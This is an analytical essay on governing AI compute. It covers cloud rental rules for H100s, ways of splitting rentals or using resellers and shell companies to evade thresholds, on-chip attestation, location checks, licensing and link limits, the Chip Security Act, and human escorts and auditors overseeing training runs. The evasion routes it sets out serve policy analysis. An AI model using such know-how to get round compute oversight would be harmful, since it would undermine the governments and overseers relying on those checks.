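A company that wants 8,000 H100s without a licence could try to rent them in smaller lots. Opening accounts in the names of several subsidiaries should not work at a single provider, since they share an ultimate parent. Two unrelated Chinese companies that each rent 500 H100s from the Norwegian operator are a harder case. Their chips total 15.8 million TPP, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer say the rule does not make clear whether the operator must add them up. Katten advise operators to keep a running total for each customer group. Until BIS clarifies the point, a cautious operator would also keep a single total across all its restricted customers.

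Spreading the work over unrelated providers is a better way around the rule, because data centres that don't pool their resources aren't linked. Eleven providers, each renting out 757 H100s, would supply enough for a run of 10^26 operations in a year while each stayed below the threshold. The company would still have to train one model across eleven sites, with much slower connections between sites than within them. This is possible in principle but would probably waste a lot of the computing power. Running finished models or many small experiments would waste much less, because the sites wouldn't need to work together.

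Heim and Egan foresaw this kind of splitting and proposed two ways to detect it. Providers would report to the government every six months how much computing power they were supplying to each region, so that officials could spot a sudden rise in rentals just below the threshold. Providers would also compare their lists of customers who were close to the threshold. They could do this with private set intersection, a cryptographic technique that lets two companies find the names on both their lists without revealing the rest.

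The November rule's threshold does not depend on such a comparison, which would only work if the company used the same identity everywhere. Eleven shell companies with different names and apparently different owners would produce no match. Regional totals might still show the rise if the providers had traced the shell companies to China, but tracing them is the difficult part.

### Resellers and hidden owners

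Much computing power reaches its user through brokers and resellers. The Norwegian operator might rent 1,000 H100s to a reseller in Dubai, which rents them to the Shenzhen company. The operator can see that the chips are busy, but it contracts with and bills the reseller, not the Shenzhen company.

The rule covers this arrangement if the operator or its supplier knows about it, so both have a reason to find out. Katten recommends contracts that forbid resale to restricted companies and let the operator audit customers and suspend or end their service. These clauses let an operator cut off a dishonest reseller without waiting for BIS. They also work reasonably well against a reseller that refuses to name its customers, since the refusal is a warning sign. They work less well against one that supplies a convincing false list, because an operator with idle chips has little commercial reason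 to audit it thoroughly.

BIS can also notify a particular supplier that it needs a licence for certain shipments, whatever the supplier's own checks have found. This helps when BIS has intelligence that the supplier lacks, but someone in government has to identify the suspicious buyer first.

A customer's ownership can be hard to assess even when the customer is honest. The licence requirement depends on the location of a company's headquarters and of its ultimate parent, but the customer checks must cover any direct or indirect ownership or control. Suppose a Chinese founder moves a company's headquarters to Singapore and keeps 30 per cent of the shares, while American and Japanese funds hold the rest. A supplier has to ask about the founder's stake, and may then be unsure whether it means a licence is needed. Holland & Knight think BIS is reading "ultimate parent" broadly enough to include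 control as well as ownership. BIS says the wider checks are there to stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings and spin-offs, and a narrow ownership test would be easy to avoid. But suppliers in doubt will be tempted to turn away companies that moved for ordinary business reasons.

### Customers' privacy

Heim and Egan argued that control through the provider need not sacrifice privacy, since providers already collect usage data for billing. That is fair for chip-hours. They also proposed limiting identity checks to the largest users, keeping commercially sensitive figures confidential, and having information flow only from companies to the government, partly to avoid breaking competition law.

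The November rule requires suppliers and operators to collect much more than billing data, including who owns their customers, who their customers' customers are and, for the recommender exception, the purpose of the work. It does not require an operator to read a customer's training data, although it is hard to see how else an operator could be certain that a recommender system never generates text. Operators will probably rely on the customer's written assurance and a right to audit.

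Some of the information goes to companies rather than officials. To buy servers, the Norwegian operator has to give a supplier enough information about its customer checks to satisfy BIS. That supplier may also sell to the operator's competitors. The French developer may have to tell the operator which companies receive its models, even if none of them is Chinese.

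## Building the control into the chip

Export licences depend on what buyers and sellers tell BIS before a sale, and a cloud provider can check only the chips it runs. The case for building controls into the chip is that they would stay with it, even if it reached an unknown buyer.

Smugglers benefit when the seller loses track of the chips. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, says a shell company or distributor usually imports the chips legally into a country such as Malaysia. Someone then relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company disappears. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000. An estimate in the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill of that name, puts the number of chips smuggled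 in 2024 at 140,000, worth $5–7 billion.

Some proposed mechanisms only let a chip prove what it is or roughly where it is. Others would slow the chip down or stop it. Nearly all depend on attestation, a way for a chip to prove its identity to someone far away.

### How a chip proves its identity

Each chip needs a secret number called a private key, which the manufacturer sets permanently in the silicon. The chip uses this key to sign messages. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature but can't produce one.

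To test a chip, a verifier sends it a new random number. The chip adds a description of itself and its software, signs the whole message and sends it back. If the signature matches the public key on record, the reply came from that chip. The random number prevents anyone from passing off an old reply as a new one.

Nvidia's H100 already has security controls built into the chip. According to Ansari, Nvidia fuses keys onto the chip at manufacture, and the chip checks before it starts that its firmware (the low-level software that operates it) carries a valid signature. Nvidia designed these features for cloud computing, where customers share machines they don't own and want proof that their data is safe.

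A valid reply shows which chip answered and what software it was running, but not where the chip was, who owned it or what it was computing. It also proves nothing if the private key has leaked. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls protecting this key the main security issue for remote location checks, because anyone who extracted it could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

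### Location from the speed of light

To check a chip's location, a verifier times the same exchange. A landmark server, a trusted machine in a known place, sends the random number and measures how long the signed reply takes. Since no signal travels faster than light, that time sets the maximum distance between the chip and the server.

If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal had at most 5 milliseconds to travel in each direction. Light travels at about 200,000 km per second in optical fibre and 300,000 in a vacuum, so:

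200,000 km/s × 0.005 s = 1,000 km

300,000 km/s × 0.005 s = 1,500 km

If the signal travelled through fibre, the chip is at most 1,000 km away. A verifier who can't be sure the signal used fibre should set the limit at 1,500 km. The chip is normally much closer, because indirect cable routes and the time it takes to sign its reply add to the delay.

A 10-millisecond reply to a landmark in Kuala Lumpur would show that a chip was not in China, because Hainan, China's southern island province, is nearly 1,900 km away and the mainland is farther. The same reply to a landmark in Hanoi would not rule out China, because the Chinese border is less than 200 km from the city. The reply to Hanoi would have to arrive in about one millisecond.

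The test can rule out locations, but it can't determine the chip's address. If it shows that a chip is within 1,000 km of a landmark, the chip could be anywhere in a circle of 3.1 million square kilometres, nearly the area of India. Adding landmarks narrows the area to the overlap between their circles, which will still contain many buildings.

A slow reply may mean that the chip is far away or that the network is congested. Repeating the test helps, because the fastest reply sets the tightest limit on the chip's distance. An operator can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its replies, but can't make it seem nearer as long as only that chip can sign them. So the test is more likely to raise a false alarm about a chip that is where it should be than to clear a smuggled one.

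Transformer reports a successful demonstration on H100s, using servers in Google's commercial cloud as landmarks, but gives no measured accuracy. The Action Fund also mentions working H100 prototypes. It says the method can locate a chip to within about 50 miles (80 km), but this is a general claim about the method, not a result from the prototypes. To show that a chip is within 80 km, a landmark would need to receive its reply within 0.8 milliseconds over fibre, or just over half a millisecond if the signal travelled at the full speed of light, including the time the chip takes to sign. This is only possible if the landmark is close to the data centre.

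Ansari cites an estimated cost of less than $1 million over several years for a network of several dozen landmarks. Transformer cites a higher IAPS estimate of $2.5–12.5 million a year, based on 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each. Even $12.5 million is small in this market, enough to buy about 250 to 350 chips at the prices implied by the Action Fund's smuggling estimate.

A chip that doesn't reply is a bigger problem. It may be in a smuggler's warehouse, or in a secure facility whose owner has good reason to keep its chips offline. A missing reply is useful only if someone has to explain it, and checking the explanation may require a visit.

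A correct location also doesn't reveal who is using the chip. The H100s that the Shenzhen company rents in Norway would pass every location test, because they are in Norway.

### Nvidia's tracking software

Nvidia already has software, called Fleet Intelligence, that does part of this. Nvidia announced it as an opt-in service that customers would install themselves to monitor power use, faults and performance. It also estimates a chip's location from the delay in the chip's communications with Nvidia's servers. PC Guide compares its accuracy to that of looking up an internet address, which is usually enough to identify a country but often not a city.

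On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use the software if they are outside the United States. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the service is free and monitors more than 100,000 GPUs, fewer than the Action Fund estimates were smuggled in 2024 alone. Nvidia also said it would keep visiting customers' sites to check that its products were still there.

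The requirement has some large gaps. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no start date and did not explain exactly how it would verify locations during an audit. The software collects data from Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but offers cryptographic attestation only for the last two, which leaves out the H100 and H200, both Hopper chips. Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for refusing, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. A front company that claims to be buying chips for its own use might also not count as a neocloud.

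### Offline licensing

Location checks may reveal that a chip is missing, but they don't disable it. Offline licensing is meant to make the chip useless to anyone who can't get permission to keep using it.

1. The chip starts with a budget, such as a number of operations, and a counter that falls as the chip works.
2. Before the budget runs out, the chip generates a random number. Its operator sends this to the licensing authority with a request for more.
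3. If the authority agrees, it signs a permit containing that random number and a new budget.
4. The chip checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits. Because of the random number, the permit works only on that chip, and only once.
5. If the counter reaches zero and no valid permit has arrived, the chip slows down or stops.

The permit is a small file that someone could carry into the building, so the chip doesn't need a permanent internet connection.

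An H100 can perform about 10^15 16-bit operations per second, so a budget for 30 days at full speed would be 2.6 × 10^21 operations. At 40 per cent of full speed, the same budget would last 75 days. The authority could also issue permits for a set number of days, which would be simpler to administer but would limit the amount of work less precisely.

Ansari describes a version of chip licensing, studied by the US research organisation RAND, in which an unlicensed chip runs at 1 per cent of its normal performance. A cluster of 10,000 unlicensed chips would do the work of 100 licensed ones. Intel On Demand, which controls access to chip features in a similar way, is a commercial precedent.

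A more drastic design, by the compute security researcher James Petrie, would spread thousands of tiny security blocks across the chip. Each would shut off a piece of essential circuitry when the block's allowance ran out. At up to 40,000 transistors per block, 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5 per cent of an H100's transistors. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors would be enough once designers had added protection against tampering.

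Neither design exists as a working AI chip. The H100 has counters that record its operations, and engineers could adapt them for licensing. But the counters were made to find faults, and the chip's own firmware can access them, so Ansari considers adapting them the weakest approach against a determined opponent.

If the mechanism worked, the authority would not have to find smuggled chips, because the chips would use up their budgets and whoever had them would need to ask for more. A front company could get around this by staying in business and requesting permits for chips it has already passed on. Requiring a location check with each request would make that harder. Some researchers go further and propose region locking, in which a chip stops working if its location can't be verified.

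Honest users would face a new risk, because a mistake or breakdown at the licensing office could stop an entire data centre. Sastry and colleagues called this kind of remote enforcement "highly speculative" in 2024. Some proposals nevertheless rely on such permits to halt large training runs worldwide.

### Limits on the links between chips

Another approach lets each chip run at full speed but makes it hard to combine thousands of them. When many chips train one model, each calculates adjustments to the weights and has to share them with the others. Answering users takes much less communication, because mostly text goes in and out.

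For a model with 100 billion weights, one full set of adjustments to the weights is 200 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, while a page of text is a few kilobytes. A proposal that grew out of a BIS consultation would limit chips to less than 1 gigabyte per second when they communicate outside their approved group, or pod. A page of text would still go through almost instantly, but sending the adjustments would take more than three minutes, and ordinary training needs to share them every few seconds.

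Scher and Thiergart find it promising to limit the links between groups of chips, for example by building pods of 128 chips with fast links inside and very slow links to the outside. They think governments could do this with small changes to existing technology if inspectors had physical access, and that the inspectors wouldn't need to see any code. Ansari rates limits inside the chip as speculative and limits imposed on the surrounding equipment as near-term. Scher and Thiergart's proposal is closer to the second kind.

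New training methods are the main threat to this approach. Developers can now share adjustments much less often, and one project, INTELLECT-1, shared them only once every 38 minutes. If that worked for the 100-billion-weight model, a pause of three and a half minutes would waste less than a tenth of the training time. Ansari reports that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections, though it is unclear whether such methods can work for the largest models. He also found no published analysis of what limit would stop frontier training without harming legitimate scientific computing.

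### Guarantee processors

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would put a second, trusted processor next to the AI chip. Both would sit in a sealed enclosure, and everything going in or out would pass through the guarantee processor. It could count operations, record fingerprints of the training data, control which other chips the AI chip communicates with, or enforce permits like those above. If someone broke into the enclosure, the guarantee processor would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the chip.

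The design is flexible because governments could agree on new rules without replacing the hardware. If a permit allowed 10^25 operations and the guarantee processors could account for every chip-hour, a developer could also show, without revealing its model, that it had no capacity left for a larger, secret run. Petrie and colleagues, who proposed FlexHEG, recommend open-source designs for the guarantee processor so that rival countries can inspect how it works.

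They are confident that some version is feasible but accept that early ones may have to compromise on security and support only simple rules. Strong physical protection could take several years. Nobody has published an estimate of how much the AI chip would slow down if all its communications had to pass through another processor. That slowdown could decide whether anyone would willingly use the design in a cluster that depends on fast links.

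### What is ready, and what happens to older chips

Ansari's taxonomy, published in April 2026, also rates its 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale: deployable now, near-term (needing engineering work but no basic research), in need of research and development, or speculative. Some mechanisms get different ratings for different versions.

Eight are deployable now in at least one version: cloud billing records, software that recognises AI workloads, electricity monitoring, analysis of trade data, physical inspection, suspension of cloud accounts, export controls and reporting of large training runs. None of them depends on a control built into the chip. The chip-based mechanisms come out like this:

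| Mechanism | What it can do | Ansari's rating | Use with existing chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Identify a chip and its software | Near-term with commercial hardware; needs research to withstand a hostile state | Yes, if the chip already holds a key, as the H100 does |
| Location verification | Rule out distant places | Near-term in software; needs research for tamper-resistant hardware | Possible through a software update on H100s |
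| Offline licensing | Slow or stop a chip | Needs research | Weak version using existing counters; stronger ones need new chips |
| Limits on links | Prevent efficient training across many chips | Near-term around the machines; speculative inside the chip | Possible from outside, with inspectors |
| FlexHEG | Record activity and enforce rules | Needs research | Scher and Thiergart think one version could be retrofitted |

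These ratings are one researcher's reading of the public literature, and chipmakers may have made more progress in private. Nvidia's announcement seven months later suggests that software-based location checks were closer to use than the taxonomy implied.

The other chip-based controls would take much longer to have an effect. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years before enough of the chips in use had the new mechanism, or five and a half to eight years in total. Such a mandate is possible because chip manufacturing is concentrated, and Ansari's more pessimistic estimate is that this concentration will end around 2032. Older chips without controls would also become more attractive to smugglers, though they would lose value as newer chips outperformed them.

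Adding the control to existing chips would shorten the wait. Scher and Thiergart believe that developers could design and test one form of FlexHEG for this purpose in less than two years. Somebody would still have to find the chips and install it, so this works for chips in declared data centres but not for smuggled ones.

People with physical access to trusted hardware have defeated its protections before, so a capable owner could break any of these controls. Ansari argues that they don't have to be perfect. To deter companies and smugglers, they only have to make cheating cost more than complying. A government has far greater resources, but it would still struggle to tamper with thousands of chips one at a time, and if the chips were designed well, tampering would leave evidence for inspectors.

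### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, the companion bill on tracking chips, has been before Congress since May 2025. The original text, reproduced in AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), would have required that within 180 days every covered chip have a location-verification mechanism before export. Licence holders would also have had to report credible information that a chip had been moved, passed to another user or tampered with.

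A House committee approved a rewritten version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), proposed for the House defence bill on 28 June, is much more cautious than the original. The Commerce Department would first study the available mechanisms and report to Congress within 210 days. It would then propose regulations within 270 days of enactment and issue a final rule within a year.

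The requirement also no longer has to be met with a location check. Exported chips would need a mechanism that can reliably verify whether they have been illegally diverted, which could be regular on-site audits, periodic statements from a US-headquartered company that controls the chips and can account for all of them, or pinging a landmark server. The law began as a mandate for tracking technology but could end up relying heavily on people counting chips. Commerce could also set different requirements for different regions and buyers, so an American cloud provider in Johor might only have to certify its inventory while a local company nearby had to run location software.

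The June text does not direct Commerce to require anything that may hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A kill switch lets someone disable a chip remotely, and geofencing disables it outside a permitted area. The text also does not mandate location verification that needs physical changes to hardware. It excludes chips inside the United States and chips not designed or marketed for AI data centres.

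The original bill would have had Commerce study ways to verify what a chip was computing and to change how illicitly acquired chips functioned. The June version mentions neither. The original would also have made Commerce require any improved mechanisms it judged appropriate, while the June version would let Commerce choose whether to require them later. Commerce could also waive the requirements if they put too great a burden on American competitiveness, after giving Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed justification.

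According to Eastland's unnamed sources, by early December 2026 the Act was due to go into the annual defence bill with minimal changes. It still allowed inventory monitoring instead of location tracking. If it became law at the end of December, the final rule would be due about a year later.

### The dispute over backdoors

Nvidia summed up its position on such features as "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A backdoor is a hidden way into a system. According to Transformer, the company worries that foreign customers will stop trusting American chips. A buyer can't inspect billions of transistors, so it has to rely on the manufacturer's word. If American law requires tracking, competitors such as Huawei can present their own chips as safer, even if they are slower.

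Chinese authorities have already questioned the security of Nvidia's processors, and according to Transformer, the tracking bill appears to have fuelled their concerns. Critics also compare the bill to the Clipper Chip, an American encryption device from the 1990s that gave the government a built-in way to read private communications. The government abandoned the chip after a public backlash.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that location software would do none of the things Nvidia warns about. It says the software would work openly through channels that data centres already use to manage their chips, and could not read customers' data or switch anything off. Nvidia's own software, Fleet Intelligence, supports this argument. According to TechSpot, it can show that a chip is in a prohibited region but cannot disable the chip.

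That is a good answer to the charge that location checks are kill switches, but it does not apply to offline licensing, which is supposed to stop the chip when a permit is withheld. Much of the public argument treats the two as the same technology, which helps both opponents of tracking and supporters of stronger controls who want to sound reassuring.

Some of the Action Fund's other replies are too strong. It says the Act forbids kill switches, but the clause it quotes only says that the Act doesn't require them, and the June text is worded the same way. It also says location data would stay with companies unless there was a problem to report. But both the 2025 and June 2026 texts would let Commerce keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip and require companies to supply that information. Nvidia's assurance that features "controlled by the user" are not backdoors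 is less comforting to foreign neoclouds now that the company plans to make them install the software.

The industry's claim that tracking may not be feasible has become harder to defend. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) recounts an interview in which Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him tracking was feasible. By his account their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing. Nvidia did not comment, but less than three weeks later it announced its own requirement. The association may still be right that nobody has tested tracking on a global scale against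 people trying to defeat it.

Supporters also argue that tracking could help American companies sell more chips, because officials would have less reason to block sales to countries with a smuggling problem. Richard Rudometkin, whose company supplies Nvidia systems in Malaysia, told Martin the company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped customers get approval.

None of this is likely to reassure Chinese buyers. An Nvidia chip already runs firmware that the company can update, so its owner has to trust Nvidia, and the government with authority over Nvidia, whether or not Congress passes the Act.

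## Supervisors who stay with the machine

A competent supervisor in the building could find out much about what the Shenzhen company is doing with the chips it rents in Norway. Neither a location check nor the operator's billing records would show this. The supervisor could look at the training data, ask the customer's engineers what a new batch of it was for, test the half-trained model, and stop the run before anyone downloaded the weights. A person who understands the work may also notice something that the designers of rules and devices didn't anticipate. Some customers might prefer a supervisor to stricter reporting rules, because the supervisor can inspect the data without taking it away.

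Ships take on pilots and nuclear material travels under guard for similar reasons. Escorts have also supervised computers, with mixed results that four tests help explain. An escort needs enough expertise to follow the work, and without it can only watch. The escort has to be present continuously, because a computer can do forbidden work between visits. The escort also needs the power to halt the work on the spot. Finally, the escort has to be independent, so that neither their pay nor their next contract depends on the people they supervise.

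### American supercomputers in India and China

The closest precedent for escorting AI chips is the supercomputer trade of the 1980s and 1990s. Cray supercomputers could forecast monsoons or help design missiles, so the US government allowed some to be sold abroad only under supervision.

India wanted a US supercomputer for its weather service. It first asked for a dual-processor model, which Washington considered too advanced, and settled for a less powerful one in October 1987, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996) reports that the machine went to a forecasting centre in New Delhi and stayed under direct US security until 1994.

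*High-Performance Computing* (Goodman, Levin and colleagues, 1994) describes the general US safeguards of the period. The Supercomputer Safeguards Plan covered machines capable of at least 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), roughly a five-millionth of an H100's speed. Citizens of restricted countries could not go near the computer. Supervisors controlled the passwords and decided which programs could run and under what conditions, and the machine had no connection to any network or remote terminal. The plan also required secure usage logs, inspected daily, and a record of how each program behaved as it ran.

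Some evidence suggests that supervision in New Delhi worked. In a March 1993 article reproduced in *Delayed delivery obsoleted a Cray XMP-EA SN1205 before delivery* (2021), Stuart Auerbach describes an Indian press report about scientists who wanted the weather centre's Cray for "urgent calculations" on a combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles but did not get access. Cray had a commercial reason to publicise the story, but the Indian press told it as a complaint about American highhandedness, which makes it more believable.

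Those scientists had asked openly, but it is harder to detect a weapons calculation that an authorised user submits as weather research. Goodman and colleagues say logs can show who is using which programs, for how long and with what resources, but not what larger problem a program is being used to solve. They add that the difficulty of telling running applications apart had caused problems for such arrangements before.

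The Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore agreed to buy a second Cray, for $10 million. The company built it, but US officials argued for two years about how to safeguard it, and the deal fell through in December 1992. India had meanwhile spent $10 million developing its own supercomputer, the Param, which linked as many as 256 small, readily available computers. Auerbach reports that the latest Param was 28 times more powerful than the Cray India had agreed to buy. India could use it in its nuclear programme without restrictions, and had already sold machines to two research institutes in Russia.

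Gary Milhollin, who directed the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, a Washington think tank, thought the outcome vindicated American policy because India had been forced to build its own machine. The comparison of speeds probably overstates the Param's performance, since Goodman and colleagues warn that linked processors need sophisticated software to do useful work at close to their theoretical speed. But a supervisor who stays with a machine has no leverage over a customer who no longer needs it.

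China was the other contested buyer. In 1992 Cray proposed to sell a $2 million supercomputer to the Chinese weather service. Senator Jesse Helms said it was nearly 14 times as fast as any computer the United States and its allies had sold to Beijing. The Pentagon objected that China could use it for work on nuclear weapons and missiles. A Cray spokesman told the Los Angeles Times that it would be "a highly secured system" for weather only (*China Computer Sale Causes Split*, 1992). President Bush cleared the sale five days before he left office, over the objections of the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, according to Time's *A Chinese Puzzle for Clinton*.

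American supervision was much weaker in China than in New Delhi. According to the U.S. House Select Committee's *High Performance Computers* (1999), China resisted on-site visits after delivery until June 1998, so Washington could not verify where American high-performance computers were or how they were being used. A new agreement then allowed some visits, but these could establish only a computer's location. China may have received 603 American machines since 1996. The committee judged that China was using high-performance computers for nuclear weapons work, but said only that buyers might have diverted the American ones. Its findings cover the whole trade, so they don't show how well Cray secured the weather service's machine.

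The American conditions on a Cray computer in Hong Kong were strict enough to annoy the people it was for. According to Tech Monitor, the Hong Kong Observatory kept the machine behind a glass wall, under 24-hour camera surveillance, and only a handful of officers with security clearance had access. Chan Chik-cheung, a senior forecaster, was not one of them. "I can see it, but not touch it," he said. He also pointed out that a computer able to model the atmosphere could model a nuclear bomb. Camera footage would show who entered the room, but not which of the two the computer was modelling.

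### How the safeguards faded

The US relaxed its safeguards as ordinary computers got faster. The Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets High-Speed Computers* reports that Cray and US officials argued the security plan for one Israeli university network minimised the risk because Cray staff would have access to the machine. No American would have had access to a machine intended for a secret Israeli military site, and a US review group voted against that sale. The US then raised the threshold for requiring a security plan to 7,000 MTOPS, about 36 times the earlier figure. The machine fell below the new threshold, so the sale could go ahead without a plan, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site*.

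Where plans survived, much of the supervision passed to the buyer. BIS's *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)*, a standard version from after April 2006, requires round-the-clock security monitoring. Security staff must check usage logs, inspect programs where necessary, and remove any that break the licence conditions, which gives them real power to halt the work. But the buyer signs the plan and promises to carry it out, and nothing in the text requires the security staff to come from outside. Their independence depends on US inspectors, who may arrive at short notice and go through the programs and two years of logs. Most commercial buyers faced less supervision and usually only had to certify how they would use the computer.

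### Microsoft's digital escorts

For nearly a decade Microsoft used escorts for a different purpose, letting foreign engineers help maintain the US Defense Department's cloud systems. The Department required anyone handling its sensitive data to be a US citizen, national or permanent resident. Much of Microsoft's workforce was abroad, so the company hired Americans with security clearances to enter the foreign engineers' commands. The news organisation ProPublica revealed the arrangement in 2025.

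An engineer in China would open an online ticket for a job, such as updating a firewall, and an escort in the United States would pick it up. They met on a video call. The engineer briefly described the work and sent the commands, and the escort copied them into the government's system. Some of the data directly supported military operations, though none was classified.

So the escort was present for every command and could refuse to enter it. According to Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, an escort who suspected malicious activity would end the session and file a report. But he conceded that an escort would not know if a script called "fix_servers.sh" did something harmful. In his account, escorts were mainly there to stop engineers from seeing passwords and customer data, which takes much less skill than catching sabotage by a professional.

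A contractor's advertisement for the job offered pay from $18 an hour and required a security clearance, but listed technical skills only as preferred. One working escort told ProPublica that an engineer could install an update that let an outsider into the network. The escort said someone would eventually catch it, but added, "Will that get caught before damage is done? No idea." The escort had raised the skills gap with Microsoft over several years.

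Microsoft replied that escorts received specific training and that the foreign engineers had no direct access to customer systems or data. It said it also had other safeguards, including automated code reviews and an internal approval process. These safeguards may have caught problems that escorts missed. ProPublica found no proven attack through the escort system, though such an attack would be hard to trace.

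The escorts also weren't very independent, since they worked for contractors that Microsoft paid. The Defense Department could do little to make up for that, because it barely knew the escorts existed. Its own information technology agency had trouble finding anyone who had heard of them. Microsoft said it had disclosed the arrangement, but a security plan it had submitted to the Department, which ProPublica later obtained, did not mention foreign engineers.

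Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers on these systems in July 2025. According to ProPublica, the Department issued new requirements in September. Foreign staff must come from "non-adversarial countries", and their escorts must be technically qualified in the system they are giving access to. Providers must log every command along with the identities of the escort and the engineer. ProPublica also reports that Congress wrote a ban on access from China and other adversarial countries into law in December.

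The Department therefore kept escorts for engineers from friendlier countries and tried to fix the escorts' lack of expertise. Federal guidelines for maintenance inside government offices already recommended technically qualified escorts, but Microsoft's version had dropped the technical qualification, which was the most expensive part.

### Gulf data centres and visiting officers

An American company that runs a foreign data centre can act as a kind of escort for the chips inside it. In April 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, which would run its AI services on Microsoft's cloud. A binding agreement gave the American and Emirati governments assurances about security. A cloud operator's engineers understand the machines, stay with them and can cut off a user, so they pass three of the tests more easily than a guard in a computer room. But they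 are less independent, because Microsoft would be policing a company that it partly owns and that buys its services. A government relying on Microsoft would want another way to learn of violations.

Site visits by officials have the opposite strengths. In March 2026 the Commerce Department was working on a framework that would require foreign buyers of 200,000 or more AI chips to let export control officers visit the installation sites. Gamereactor's *U.S legislation to force foreign investment when purchasing AI chips*, drawing on Reuters, says such buyers would also have to invest in American AI data centres or give security guarantees. Buyers of fewer than 1,000 chips might not need a licence if the manufacturer monitored the chips' use and prevented anyone from linking them into a cluster.

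The framework was not yet final, and the rule BIS issued in November instead relied on licences for named destinations and checks on data centres' customers. A visit would at least have shown whether 200,000 chips were where the buyer said. But an officer who leaves the same afternoon can't supervise a training run, and the House committee found the same limit on visits to China in the 1990s. The buyer could still lose its next licence because of the officer's report, but that doesn't stop the work in progress.

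### Evaluators and auditors inside AI companies

The newest proposals would put outsiders inside the companies that train the models. The news agency ANI reported that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded third-party evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match him. An evaluator who works in the building can follow a model through training and doesn't have to rely on what the company chooses to publish. But if the company only has to listen to warnings, the evaluator can't stop a training run. To do that, the evaluator would need a contractual right to pause the run and protection from being replaced for using it.

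On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the administration's new term for AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) sets out its four layers. The companies promise internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment and prevent them from hacking into other systems. An internal team makes sure the controls work and fixes problems. An independent external auditor assesses the controls, and an independent committee of the board oversees the team and the auditor.

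The companies later agreed dates with the administration, according to Reuters. By 31 December 2026, they are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have the board committee meet by then.

In these four layers, only the company can stop a model. Its controls can block an action and its internal team can repair a fault, but the auditor can only assess and the committee can only oversee. A board can order its managers to halt a run, though it would usually hear about the danger second-hand. The accord is voluntary, and says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the commitments into law. Crowell & Moring note that Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, a bill that includes independent third-party evaluation, and that California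 passed laws in October creating a process for validating AI auditors. Validation could improve auditors' expertise, but it wouldn't give them the power to stop a model.

| Supervisor | Expertise | Continuous presence | Power to halt | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US security in New Delhi | Enough to refuse an open request | Yes, until 1994 | Could deny access | Strong |
| Security staff under the later BIS plan | Must be able to inspect programs | Round the clock | Could remove a program | Weak, apart from US inspections |
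| Microsoft's digital escorts before the changes | Often inadequate | Throughout each session | Could end the session | Weak |
| American operator in the Gulf | High | Yes | Can cut off service | Limited by its business interests |
| Visiting export officers | Enough to count chips | No | Only over future exports | Strong |
| Embedded evaluators | Depends on who is chosen | Yes | Depends on the terms | Depends on who pays and can dismiss them |
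| Auditor under the accord | Not specified | Not specified | None specified | Independent in name, but the company hires it |

### Finding qualified escorts

Microsoft rejected hiring Americans to do the maintenance themselves because of the cost, according to Indy Crowley, the manager who presented the escort system to federal officials. Cost is a weaker objection for a large training run. Keeping one escort on duty around the clock for a 90-day run on 10,000 chips takes 2,160 hours, which costs about $39,000 at $18 an hour. At ten times that wage, one escort would cost about $390,000, or less than two cents for each of the run's 21.6 million chip-hours, and a team of ten would cost less than 20 cents per chip-hour.

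Qualified supervisors may be harder to find than the money. Someone who can follow a frontier training run could probably earn more by working on one, and might hope for a job at the company they are supervising. Goodman and colleagues faced a similar shortage when they considered how to supervise Western supercomputers in Russia. They suggested a commission that would include the manufacturer, export officials from both sides, and the Russian and Western researchers using the machine, who would understand the programs. But those researchers would also have wanted their own project to continue.

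## Central scheduling and limits on large training runs

The case for a central authority is that somebody has to control the total amount of training. An escort can stop the run they are monitoring, but can't tell whether the developer is training the same model in another country or whether ten competitors are about to start equally large runs. Licensing has a similar gap, because ten honest applicants can be as much of a problem as one dishonest one if the danger lies in the size of the largest models or in how fast they improve.

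Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) add in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the authority has to act before training starts. Nobody knows how large a training run would have to be to produce a dangerous model, and once one exists, governments have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who might train another.

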